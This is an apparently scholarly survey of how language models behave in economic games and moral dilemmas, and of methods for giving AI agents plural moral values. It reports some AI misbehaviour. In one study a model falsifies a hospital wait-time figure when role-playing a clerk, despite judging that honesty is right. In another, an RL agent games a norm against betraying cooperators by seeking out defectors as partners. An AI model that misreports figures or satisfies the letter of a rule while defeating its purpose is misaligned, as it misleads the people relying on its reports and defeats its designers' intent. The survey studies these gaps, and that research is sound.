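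In the Dictator Game, unlike the Ultimatum Game, the other player cannot refuse an offer. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models in both games and found that only five offered more when the other player could refuse. Four were consistently more generous than people.

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues studied open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 13B, in games like the Dictator Game. Most models split the money nearly equally, and the estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than in typical human data. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, GPT and Qwen models gave away more than people did as dictators but also accepted lower offers as responders. This reverses Fehr and Schmidt's assumption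 that being behind bothers people more than being ahead.

Models differ a lot from one another, but a single model tends to give the same answer repeatedly. Araujo and Uhlig halved their planned number of repetitions because the replies varied so little. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports similarly little variation in Charness and Rabin's two-option games. People were split between the options, while a model without special instructions chose the option on the right nearly every time in almost every game. A researcher who fills a simulation with copies of one model without special instructions is therefore likely to get a nearly uniform population, even if the model's average matches the human one.

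### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Choices in a simple test might not predict what a model does in a longer game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two in Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave each model 15 tests of its preferences, ten of them established ones, and 500 scenarios in each of three social dilemmas. They described its preferences with one formula:

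$$U = m\,[(1-w)\,X + w\,Y] + v\,E - q\,|X-Y|$$

Here X is the model's payoff, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The published formula also divides everything by a constant. The part in square brackets is the mixture that Peysakhovich and Lerer used for prosocial agents, where w is the weight on the partner's payoff. The weights m, v and q measure concern for payoffs in general, the environment and equality. Abels and colleagues also estimated how far each model planned ahead, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random, so that mistakes would not automatically count as selfishness.

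In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's. In the games, they gave their partner's payoff a weight close to zero. Suppose that a player who contributes a token to a public good loses 0.4 tokens overall and its partner gains 0.6. If we ignore equality and the environment, the player contributes when w, the partner's share of the weight, is above 0.4. The weights from the tests therefore predict that the models will contribute everything, while those from the games suggest that they will contribute nothing.

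Poor planning cannot fully explain the difference, because the difference also appeared in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The selfish pattern also appeared in more than one game, and estimates from one game predicted choices in the others fairly well. However, each model's prompt stated the exact rule its partner followed, and a model may treat such a partner differently from the recipient in a standard test. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game.

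The estimated weight on equality was near zero in both the tests and the games, whereas Cook and colleagues found strong inequality aversion. The models and tasks were different, but the formulas may also help explain the different results. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no separate term for the partner's payoff, and Engelmann and Strobel showed with human data that researchers can mistake another motive for inequality aversion if they leave that motive out.

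Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 written profiles, such as one that told them to care only about the environment. The estimated preferences broadly matched the profiles, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but the match was not precise. With the environment-only profile, the models gave the environment an average weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), telling ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard to be selfish or unselfish affected their play in trust games more than the choice of model or game did. Cook and colleagues found that giving models a demographic or social identity had a limited effect. Prompts that name a motive may therefore work better for creating a mixed population than prompts that describe a type of person, although the studies used different models and games.

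### Moral stakes in repeated dilemmas

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave nine models a direct conflict between ethics and profit. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, either in neutral terms or as a story about honouring a contract, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution. The partner always cooperated or always defected. The moral score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated, or the average share of its money that it contributed:

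| Model | Moral score, neutral version | Moral score, moral stories | Match with the partner's last move, moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 17.8% | 30.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
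| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral story, so something besides payoffs influenced their choices. The contract usually had the largest effect and privacy the smallest. All the models behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game early, and cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game.

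A low score can reflect retaliation rather than selfishness, because the score counts retaliation against a defector as immoral. A player using tit-for-tat would score only a little above 50%. The last column helps distinguish the two by showing how often a model matched its partner's move. A player that always made the same move would match about half the time, and one that copied its partner would match every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most reciprocal of the nine models, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated with little regard to what its partner did. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the results are weak evidence about their successors.

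### Judging one way and acting another

A model that cooperates less than a moral story recommends may disagree with the recommendation rather than be acting against its own judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this by asking models about the same situation twice. One prompt had the model choose an action as a person in the story, and the other had it judge what that person should do.

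One of the 248 scenarios concerns a hospital clerk named Dana, whose job depends on reporting an average emergency-room wait of under 30 minutes. The true average is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter 38, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed a screening step, and did so less often when the scenario left out the pressure.

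Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and the Llama model started from the same weights, so the difference between them must come from their later training. The gap shrank when OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting. But reasoning mainly moved OLMo-3 towards the written rule, even in stories where following it would harm someone absent.

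These were moral stories, not economic games, and the models with a gap were small. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. People have a similar gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the values that ten models and 47 people endorsed in a questionnaire only weakly matched the values behind their choices in everyday dilemmas.

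### Whose moral views the models express

Models' choices are much more alike in such dilemmas than in games about money. Across 3,000 dilemmas, *Knowing But Not Doing* found that the values expressed in models' choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. In the Ultimatum Game, models' average offers ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%. The two studies tested different sets of models, but the contrast suggests that models with similar moral views can play very differently.

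Comparisons with surveys of people also suggest that language models express a narrow range of moral views. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgments of 116 short stories with earlier judgments by a representative sample of Americans. Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity (also called purity). Among models from the same company, the larger and more capable ones differed more from the Americans.

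*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo with 100 people in each of six languages. No model fully matched the human answers, and the results were most stable in English. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models understated disagreement between countries and gave a rather liberal view of most topics. On sex before marriage, the variance between countries was 0.219 in the World Values Survey and 0.008 in GPT-2 Large's answers. That model dates from 2019, so the size of this gap is not evidence about current systems.

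### Wording and textbook games

Small changes in wording do not always matter. In the only two set-ups where Backmann and colleagues tested paraphrased prompts, the moral scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Changing what the situation is about has a much larger effect. The moral stories raised GPT-4o's score from 20.1% to 68.1%, and Cook and colleagues made models more selfish by presenting the division of money as a currency exchange.

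People respond to descriptions too, as Capraro and Rand showed by changing which option their instructions called "nice". Such sensitivity means that a weight estimated under one description may not apply under another, but it does not prove that a model has no preferences.

When given a famous experiment, a model may also repeat answers from its training data. Cook and colleagues found references to economic research in the models' written reasoning. Araujo and Uhlig examined their models' explanations and concluded that copying published results played little or no part. The explanations are weak evidence for this, since a model can reproduce a familiar answer without mentioning its source.

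Tennant and colleagues tried to prevent models from recognising the Prisoner's Dilemma by never naming it and by calling the moves "action1" and "action2", but a capable model might still recognise the game from its payoffs. It is also hard to predict whether recognition would make a model more or less cooperative, because textbooks include both the theory that rational players defect and the finding that real people often share. Recognition could also contribute to the gap that Abels and colleagues found, if models have learned the generous answers people give in standard tests but have learned less about the longer games.

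## Whether moral disagreement calls for more kinds of preference

A researcher can use language models to give simulated agents many different moral outlooks by describing them in prompts, although the agents follow the descriptions only roughly. Whether researchers should model more kinds of preference is a separate question. Tennant and colleagues think they should, because people disagree about morality.

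### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most models of social preference contain only one kind of concern.
2. People hold many different moral preferences, both within and between societies.
3. These differences change what people do in the situations that the models represent.
4. A model that leaves out such differences gives misleading results, and an agent built without regard to them behaves badly.
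5. Researchers should therefore model more kinds of preference.

Premise 1 was a fair description of the field in 2023, though Tennant and colleagues supported it with examples rather than a count. The surveys and field experiments support premise 2 well, but much of the disagreement they document is about how to weigh values that most people share. A modeller can often represent that by giving agents different weights, without adding a new kind of preference.

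Tennant and colleagues don't state premise 3, but the argument depends on it, because a disagreement that never affects behaviour makes no difference to a model of behaviour. It is also the easiest premise to attack. Moral theories that disagree in principle may agree in practice, as Parfit argued for the best versions of three of them. In Tennant and colleagues' simulations, four different moral rewards all led to constant cooperation.

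However, such agreement depends on the game. The same utilitarian, kind and deontological rewards led to different choices once agents could pick their partners. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that make decisions for organisations. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's own decision process made about equally accurate decisions. Someone who checked only the decisions would have missed this difference, which might matter in a less familiar case. Premise 3 therefore holds only in some situations. In a simple game, a modeller can check whether it holds by working out each theory's best move, then add a new type of agent only if its move differs from those of the existing types.

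The best-known evidence for premise 4 is that a selfish agent exploited the four cooperative types in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One selfish partner is enough to produce that result, so it doesn't depend on moral disagreement. The norm-follower that sought out defectors is better evidence, because its flaw appeared only when it could choose among partners that behaved differently.

The conclusion is ambiguous, and each of its three meanings needs something more than the four premises:

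| Conclusion | What becomes more varied | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations should include partners with different morals | The agents around the one under study | Evidence that the agent will meet such partners |
| A single agent should weigh several moral views | The values inside one agent | A reason to think its designer could be wrong about morality |
| People who disagree should help choose an agent's values | The people who make the decision | A reason why those people deserve a say |

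The extra requirements matter because people holding a view does not show that an agent should act on it. Some preferences are cruel, and a survey would count those too. This is a serious objection to any argument that goes straight from a survey of moral views to the values an agent ought to have. It does not rule out varied test partners, since a researcher can put a spiteful agent into a simulation without approving of spite.

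### Partners with different morals

A test population needs partners that behave differently, and different moral labels do not guarantee this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents would in effect be one type of partner, because they would all always cooperate. Tennant and colleagues also tested their agents against four fixed strategies from game theory: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat and moving at random.

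The results from earlier experiments suggest that a mixed test population should contain at least these partners:

| Partner | What it can reveal about the agent under study |
|---|---|
| One that always cooperates | Whether the agent exploits someone who never retaliates |
| A selfish learner | Whether others can learn to exploit the agent |
| A reciprocator, such as tit-for-tat | Whether the agent can maintain cooperation that depends on its own conduct |
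| An equality-seeker | Whether the agent gets stuck in mutual defection with a partner that is satisfied with it |
| One that punishes cooperators | Whether the agent keeps cooperating when this is costly |
| One that follows an unfamiliar norm, such as refusing large gifts | Whether the agent can adjust to a rule it did not meet in training |

A selfish learner is a harder test than a partner that always defects. Peysakhovich and Lerer's conditional cooperator stops cooperating with a constant defector, but it can tolerate a partner that defects once every five rounds. A learner might discover that pattern even if the designer of a fixed test strategy would not have thought of it.

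The right mix of preferences depends on the purpose. A safety test can include hostile partners that are rare in real life, because even one may do a lot of damage. A simulation of a real society needs each type in roughly the proportion found among people. To show that variety itself helps, a researcher also needs a uniform population with the same average concern for others, which most of the comparisons by McKee and colleagues lacked. In every case, the agent should be tested with some partners it has not met before, or good results may only show that it has memorised how to play against familiar ones.

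A model of cooperation need not cover all of morality if its conclusion is narrow. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, for instance, did not need preferences about purity or promises. Omissions matter more when researchers apply the conclusion to people in general, because an omitted type of agent can reverse the result. For example, a model without antisocial punishers would not help explain why the chance to punish failed to raise cooperation in some of the places that Herrmann and colleagues studied.

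Another objection is that more types mean more free parameters and so weaker tests. With six types of agent, Tennant and colleagues had 21 possible pairings to test in each of three games, and with twelve types they would have had 78. If a researcher can also adjust each type's weights and its share of the population, some combination will fit almost any result, so a good fit will be very weak evidence for the model.

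Extra preference types weaken a test mainly when the researcher can choose them after seeing the result they are meant to explain. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the types using one set of data and testing them on another. Bruhin and colleagues did this when they used types estimated from simple choices about money to predict behaviour in trust games.

### Adding up values on different scales

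The simplest way to give one agent several values is to add their rewards together, but the result depends on the scale of each reward. When Tennant and colleagues built the virtue-mixed agent, their kindness reward was 5 for cooperating, while their equality reward could never exceed 1. They reduced the kindness reward to 1 to put the two on the same scale.

The effect is easy to calculate for an agent facing a constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating gives an equality reward of 0.4 plus the full kindness reward, and defecting gives an equality reward of 1 and no kindness reward. If β is the weight on equality, the agent should defect when

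$$\beta > 0.4\beta + (1-\beta)\,k$$

where k is the size of the kindness reward. With k = 5, the agent defends itself only if β is above 0.89. With k = 1, the threshold falls to 0.625.

Kindness still has more influence than equality after this correction, because the kindness reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on what the agent does, while the equality reward in this game ranges only from 0.4 to 1. To give them the same influence at β = 0.5, the designer would have to rescale the equality reward so that it also ran from 0 to 1.

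That adjustment would work for only one game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the lowest equality reward is about 0.57, and the threshold with k = 1 is 0.7. An agent with β = 0.65 should therefore defect against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate with one in the Volunteer's Dilemma, even though its designer gave each virtue the same weight in both games. A weight of 0.5 means that two values matter equally only if the designer also says how large a difference in one is worth a given difference in the other.

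### Voting between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied a harder version of this problem, in which the designer does not know which moral theory is right. The designer gives each theory a *credence*, which is a degree of belief, and the credences add up to 1. The obvious method is to weight each theory's reward by its credence:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

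C is the credence in theory i, and W is the reward for an action under that theory.

Suppose a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The utilitarian reward is −1 for diverting it and −5 for doing nothing. The deontological reward is −1 for diverting it, because the agent would cause that harm, and 0 for doing nothing. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so it diverts the trolley. If the designer sets the deontological penalty at −10 instead of −1, diverting the trolley scores −5.5, so the agent does nothing. Both versions rank the actions the same way, and Ecoffet and Lehman see no fact that determines which scale is correct for comparison with the number of people harmed.

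They propose instead that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers. They call this *proportional say* and offer two voting-based ways to achieve it.

In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory. Every program gets the same budget to spend on votes for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its credence in that program's theory and takes the action with the highest total. Since the programs learn to vote strategically, each spends its whole budget on its favourite action, and the agent follows the theory with the higher credence. An agent with 51% credence in a theory therefore acts just like one with 100%.

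In *variance voting*, the agent calculates the votes from the rewards, which leaves no room for strategy:

$$V_i(a) = \frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here Q is the total reward that theory i assigns to an action and its later effects, μ is the average of Q over all available actions, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the values spread around that average. The published formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Multiplying all of a theory's rewards by ten makes both the top and bottom of the fraction ten times larger, so the votes stay the same.

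Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on a trolley problem with three options. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit the people on the main track. The table works out one vote with five people on the main track and equal credences, assuming that the agent only ever faces this case:

| Action | Utilitarian reward | Utilitarian vote | Deontological reward | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
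|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | 0.98 | −4 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | 0.39 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | −1.37 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The utilitarian rewards average −2.67 with a standard deviation of 1.70, so the vote for pushing is (−1 + 2.67) / 1.70, or 0.98. Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but it wins because neither ranks it last. It wins at any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%. The agent pushes the man above that range and does nothing below it.

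In the experiments, variance voting produced this compromise when the credences were fairly close, and Nash voting almost never did. Nash voting sometimes produced it when the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face, which suggests that strategic voting was part of the problem.

Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option no theory favours can change the result. In the two-option trolley problem with five people on the main track, the same calculation shows that the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding a "doomsday" action, with a reward of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian rewards to about 140. The difference between −1 and −5 then has little effect on the vote, and the agent needs a credence of about 89% to divert the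 trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman also found this effect in their trained agents, while Nash voting was unaffected.

Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a voting system without chance never picks an option that everyone ranks below another, and irrelevant options never affect its choice, one voter must decide everything. Choosing a theory at random, in proportion to its credence, avoids Arrow's result but sometimes lets a very improbable theory decide. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours a catastrophic action, the agent has about a 63% chance of taking that action at least once in 1,000 decisions.

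The outcome can also depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman considered a version in which a theory's budget depends on its credence and the strength of its vote is the square root of what it spends. With 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 20% each, and both favour the same action, deontology wins with a combined vote of 0.89. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving all theories equal budgets and applying the credences to the votes. A modeller who adds more kinds of preference to a single agent has to check for a similar problem, because the view with the most variants may otherwise win.

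These experiments used small grid worlds and one training run for each version, so they illustrate the methods but don't show how well they would work elsewhere. Ecoffet and Lehman also leave open what a credence measures, suggesting that it could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A credence of 40% could mean that the designer gives a theory a 40% chance of being right or that 40% of the people surveyed accept it, and only the first measures moral uncertainty.

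### Ranking values instead of adding them

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each value. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes a version for ethics developed by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which the designer ranks all the values. One of them, "achievement", stands for the agent's own goal and can never come first. The agent learns to maximize the highest value, then to maximize the next without giving up any of the first, and so on down the list.

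According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then turn the separate rewards back into a single one that still puts ethics first. An ordinary learning method can then learn from it. This step is called ethical embedding. Suppose one policy keeps every promise and earns 5 points, and another breaks one promise and earns 40. A penalty of more than 35 for each broken promise makes the promise-keeping policy score higher. In a small environment with known payoffs, a designer can find a penalty large enough for every such comparison. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that a single reward cannot rank *all* policies by strict priority, since ethical embedding only has to rank the best policy first.

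A strict ranking solves the problem of scale, because the agent never compares an amount of one value with an amount of another. But any gain in the highest value, however small, then outweighs any loss in the ones below it. If honesty comes first and care second, the agent must tell the truth even when a lie would save a life. The method can handle many values, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about them, since two people who rank honesty and care differently still need two different agents.

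*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) treats separate rewards as a tool for cases where the people affected have conflicting values. A designer can first look for the *Pareto set*, the policies that cannot do better on one reward without doing worse on another. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* recommends reasoning about this whole set to keep moral trade-offs visible. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, finding the efficient trade-offs does not settle which one the agent should use.

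### Whose values to use

Research on *pluralistic alignment* asks how AI systems can serve people who disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of it. Suppose someone asks a language model whether a manager should hire a cousin or a slightly better-qualified stranger, and 70% of the population favours the stranger:

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer about the cousin |
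|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Explains the case for each candidate |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Recommends the cousin if asked to put family first |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Recommends the stranger 70% of the time |

A researcher needs distributional pluralism to simulate a population, and steerable pluralism is useful for creating test partners. Overton pluralism suits an adviser but is little help to a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who has to make one move. Distributional pluralism is risky in an agent that acts outside a simulation, because it amounts to choosing a moral view at random each time the agent acts. Sorensen and colleagues say that this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

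Sorensen and colleagues also present early evidence that the usual training for helpfulness and safety makes models less representative. They compared models' answers before and after this training with survey answers from several countries. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of answers have the same distribution. The distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26, so even before this training, both models were further from Americans than the Japanese were. GPT-3 moved closer to people on a personality test, but Sorensen and colleagues advise caution because they could not confirm how the two versions of the model were related. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

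Later researchers have tried to build pluralism into models. One method, Modular Pluralism, combines a general model with several others that represent particular communities. On *VITAL* (2025), a test based on health questions, prompting a single model covered the range of reasonable views better than this method did. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset that imitates 1,500 users with invented profiles. Such data may help represent varied opinions, but a developer can collect it without asking anyone who disagrees, so it does not give people the say in an agent's values that they may deserve.

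A jury comes closer. In the version that Sorensen and colleagues describe, each member rates the model's possible responses, and a formula combines the ratings into one score:

$$w = \left[\frac{j_1^{p} + j_2^{p} + \cdots + j_n^{p}}{n}\right]^{1/p}$$

Here j₁ to jₙ are the ratings of the n jurors, p is 1 − α, and α sets how much the formula penalises unequal ratings. Suppose three jurors give one response ratings of 9, 9 and 1, and give another response 5 each. With α = 0, the score is the ordinary average, and the first response wins by 6.3 to 5. With α = 1, the score is the geometric mean, and the second wins by 5 to 4.3. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating, which is 5 for the second response and 1 for the first. Even after all the jurors have given their ratings, choosing α is a moral decision about how much a minority's strong objection should count.

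Neither a jury nor a survey removes the problem of cruel preferences. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a model matched to a population will repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. But their definition of "reasonable" includes any answer that a large part of the population accepts, so a popular cruel view would count as reasonable. They allow for further restrictions, such as safety rules, but somebody has to choose those by moral judgement rather than by counting how many people agree.

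*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replies that involving people doesn't have to mean counting every preference equally. If most people who rate a model's answers fail to notice a form of discrimination, the average rating won't reflect it. A designer could give more weight to the people most affected by the harm, who may also know most about it. Copyright holders could have a veto on questions of copying. These rules give people who disagree real influence, but they need their own moral justification, because disagreement alone doesn't provide one.

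### Norms in place of preferences

All of these methods collect people's preferences, or rewards that represent moral theories, and combine them. Some researchers think this is the wrong place to start. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose studying instead what people consider appropriate in a given situation. The same person acts differently with friends, with family and at work.

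In their theory, a *convention* is behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a *sanction* is anything that expresses approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when sanctions encourage it, or discourage its opposite, and those sanctions are a convention across a large group of strangers. For example, queuing is a norm in a town if residents routinely glare at people who push in, and do so because residents have always reacted that way.

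Leibo and colleagues argue that societies work despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because they have ways of settling conflicts. They reject the idea that members of a society share some deep goal and disagree only because they misunderstand it or one another. On this view, trying to align everyone, or every machine, with one set of values could mean that one group imposes its values on the rest.

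This would move much of the moral variety from the agents to their surroundings. A simulation could have groups with different conventions and agents that learn what each group approves of, rather than one agent that is always utilitarian and another that is always kind. This fits Capraro and Rand's finding that generous people tended to choose whichever option the instructions called "nice". It fits less well with Bruhin and colleagues' finding that three stable types could predict people's choices across several games. Both kinds of variation seem to be real, so a model of norms would probably still need agents that differ in how much they care about others.

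The obvious objection is that a norm can be bad, and Leibo and colleagues concede that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as cooperation. If a group routinely punishes generosity, holding back may become appropriate there. The theory can explain why people follow such a norm, but an agent's designer also needs a reason to accept or reject the norm.

They also argue that language models make it easier to specify good conduct. A designer of a cleaning robot once had to write a reward that distinguished a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone. A language model already has information about which one probably belongs to someone, so the designer can tell it to act as a human janitor would. This is an advantage over the reward formulas in the earlier simulations. But a model can identify the right action and still not take it, as OLMo-3 did when it played the hospital clerk.

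Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preferences for a different reason. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, and people form their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Without the reasons, it is hard to predict what someone would want in a new situation. Some values may also have no common scale. A person might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. They may prefer neither without regarding the two as equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a dollar to one would settle the choice, but it might not. A single reward number cannot represent this case, because two numbers are always either equal or ranked.

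They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, tries to weigh the values against each other in that context, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. They note that multi-objective reinforcement learning, with one reward for each value, is one way to build such a model, so they are criticising a single, all-purpose reward more than reinforcement learning itself. They accept that a single reward can be adequate in a narrow setting where people are willing to trade values against each other, such as buying groceries. A test partner in a matrix game is narrow in much the same way, so their argument gives little reason to stop using simple rewards there.

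One proposal is to guide real AI systems by standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of by people's combined preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People with different values can agree on such rules without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that many systems hardly affect outsiders, so people who disagree can each use their own system. Where a system does affect others, its designers could follow the norms that people would agree to after fair negotiation. This second answer is weaker because someone has to predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place, and a designer can easily mistake their own values for that outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly recognize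 this risk and call for political institutions in which people can actually negotiate.

A norm that people agree on is still difficult to write down. Most people would probably accept a norm against betraying cooperators, yet the agent that Tennant and colleagues trained on this norm learned to satisfy it by choosing defectors as partners. People negotiating such a standard would need to see how agents trained on it behave among partners that do not share it before they could know what they were agreeing to.
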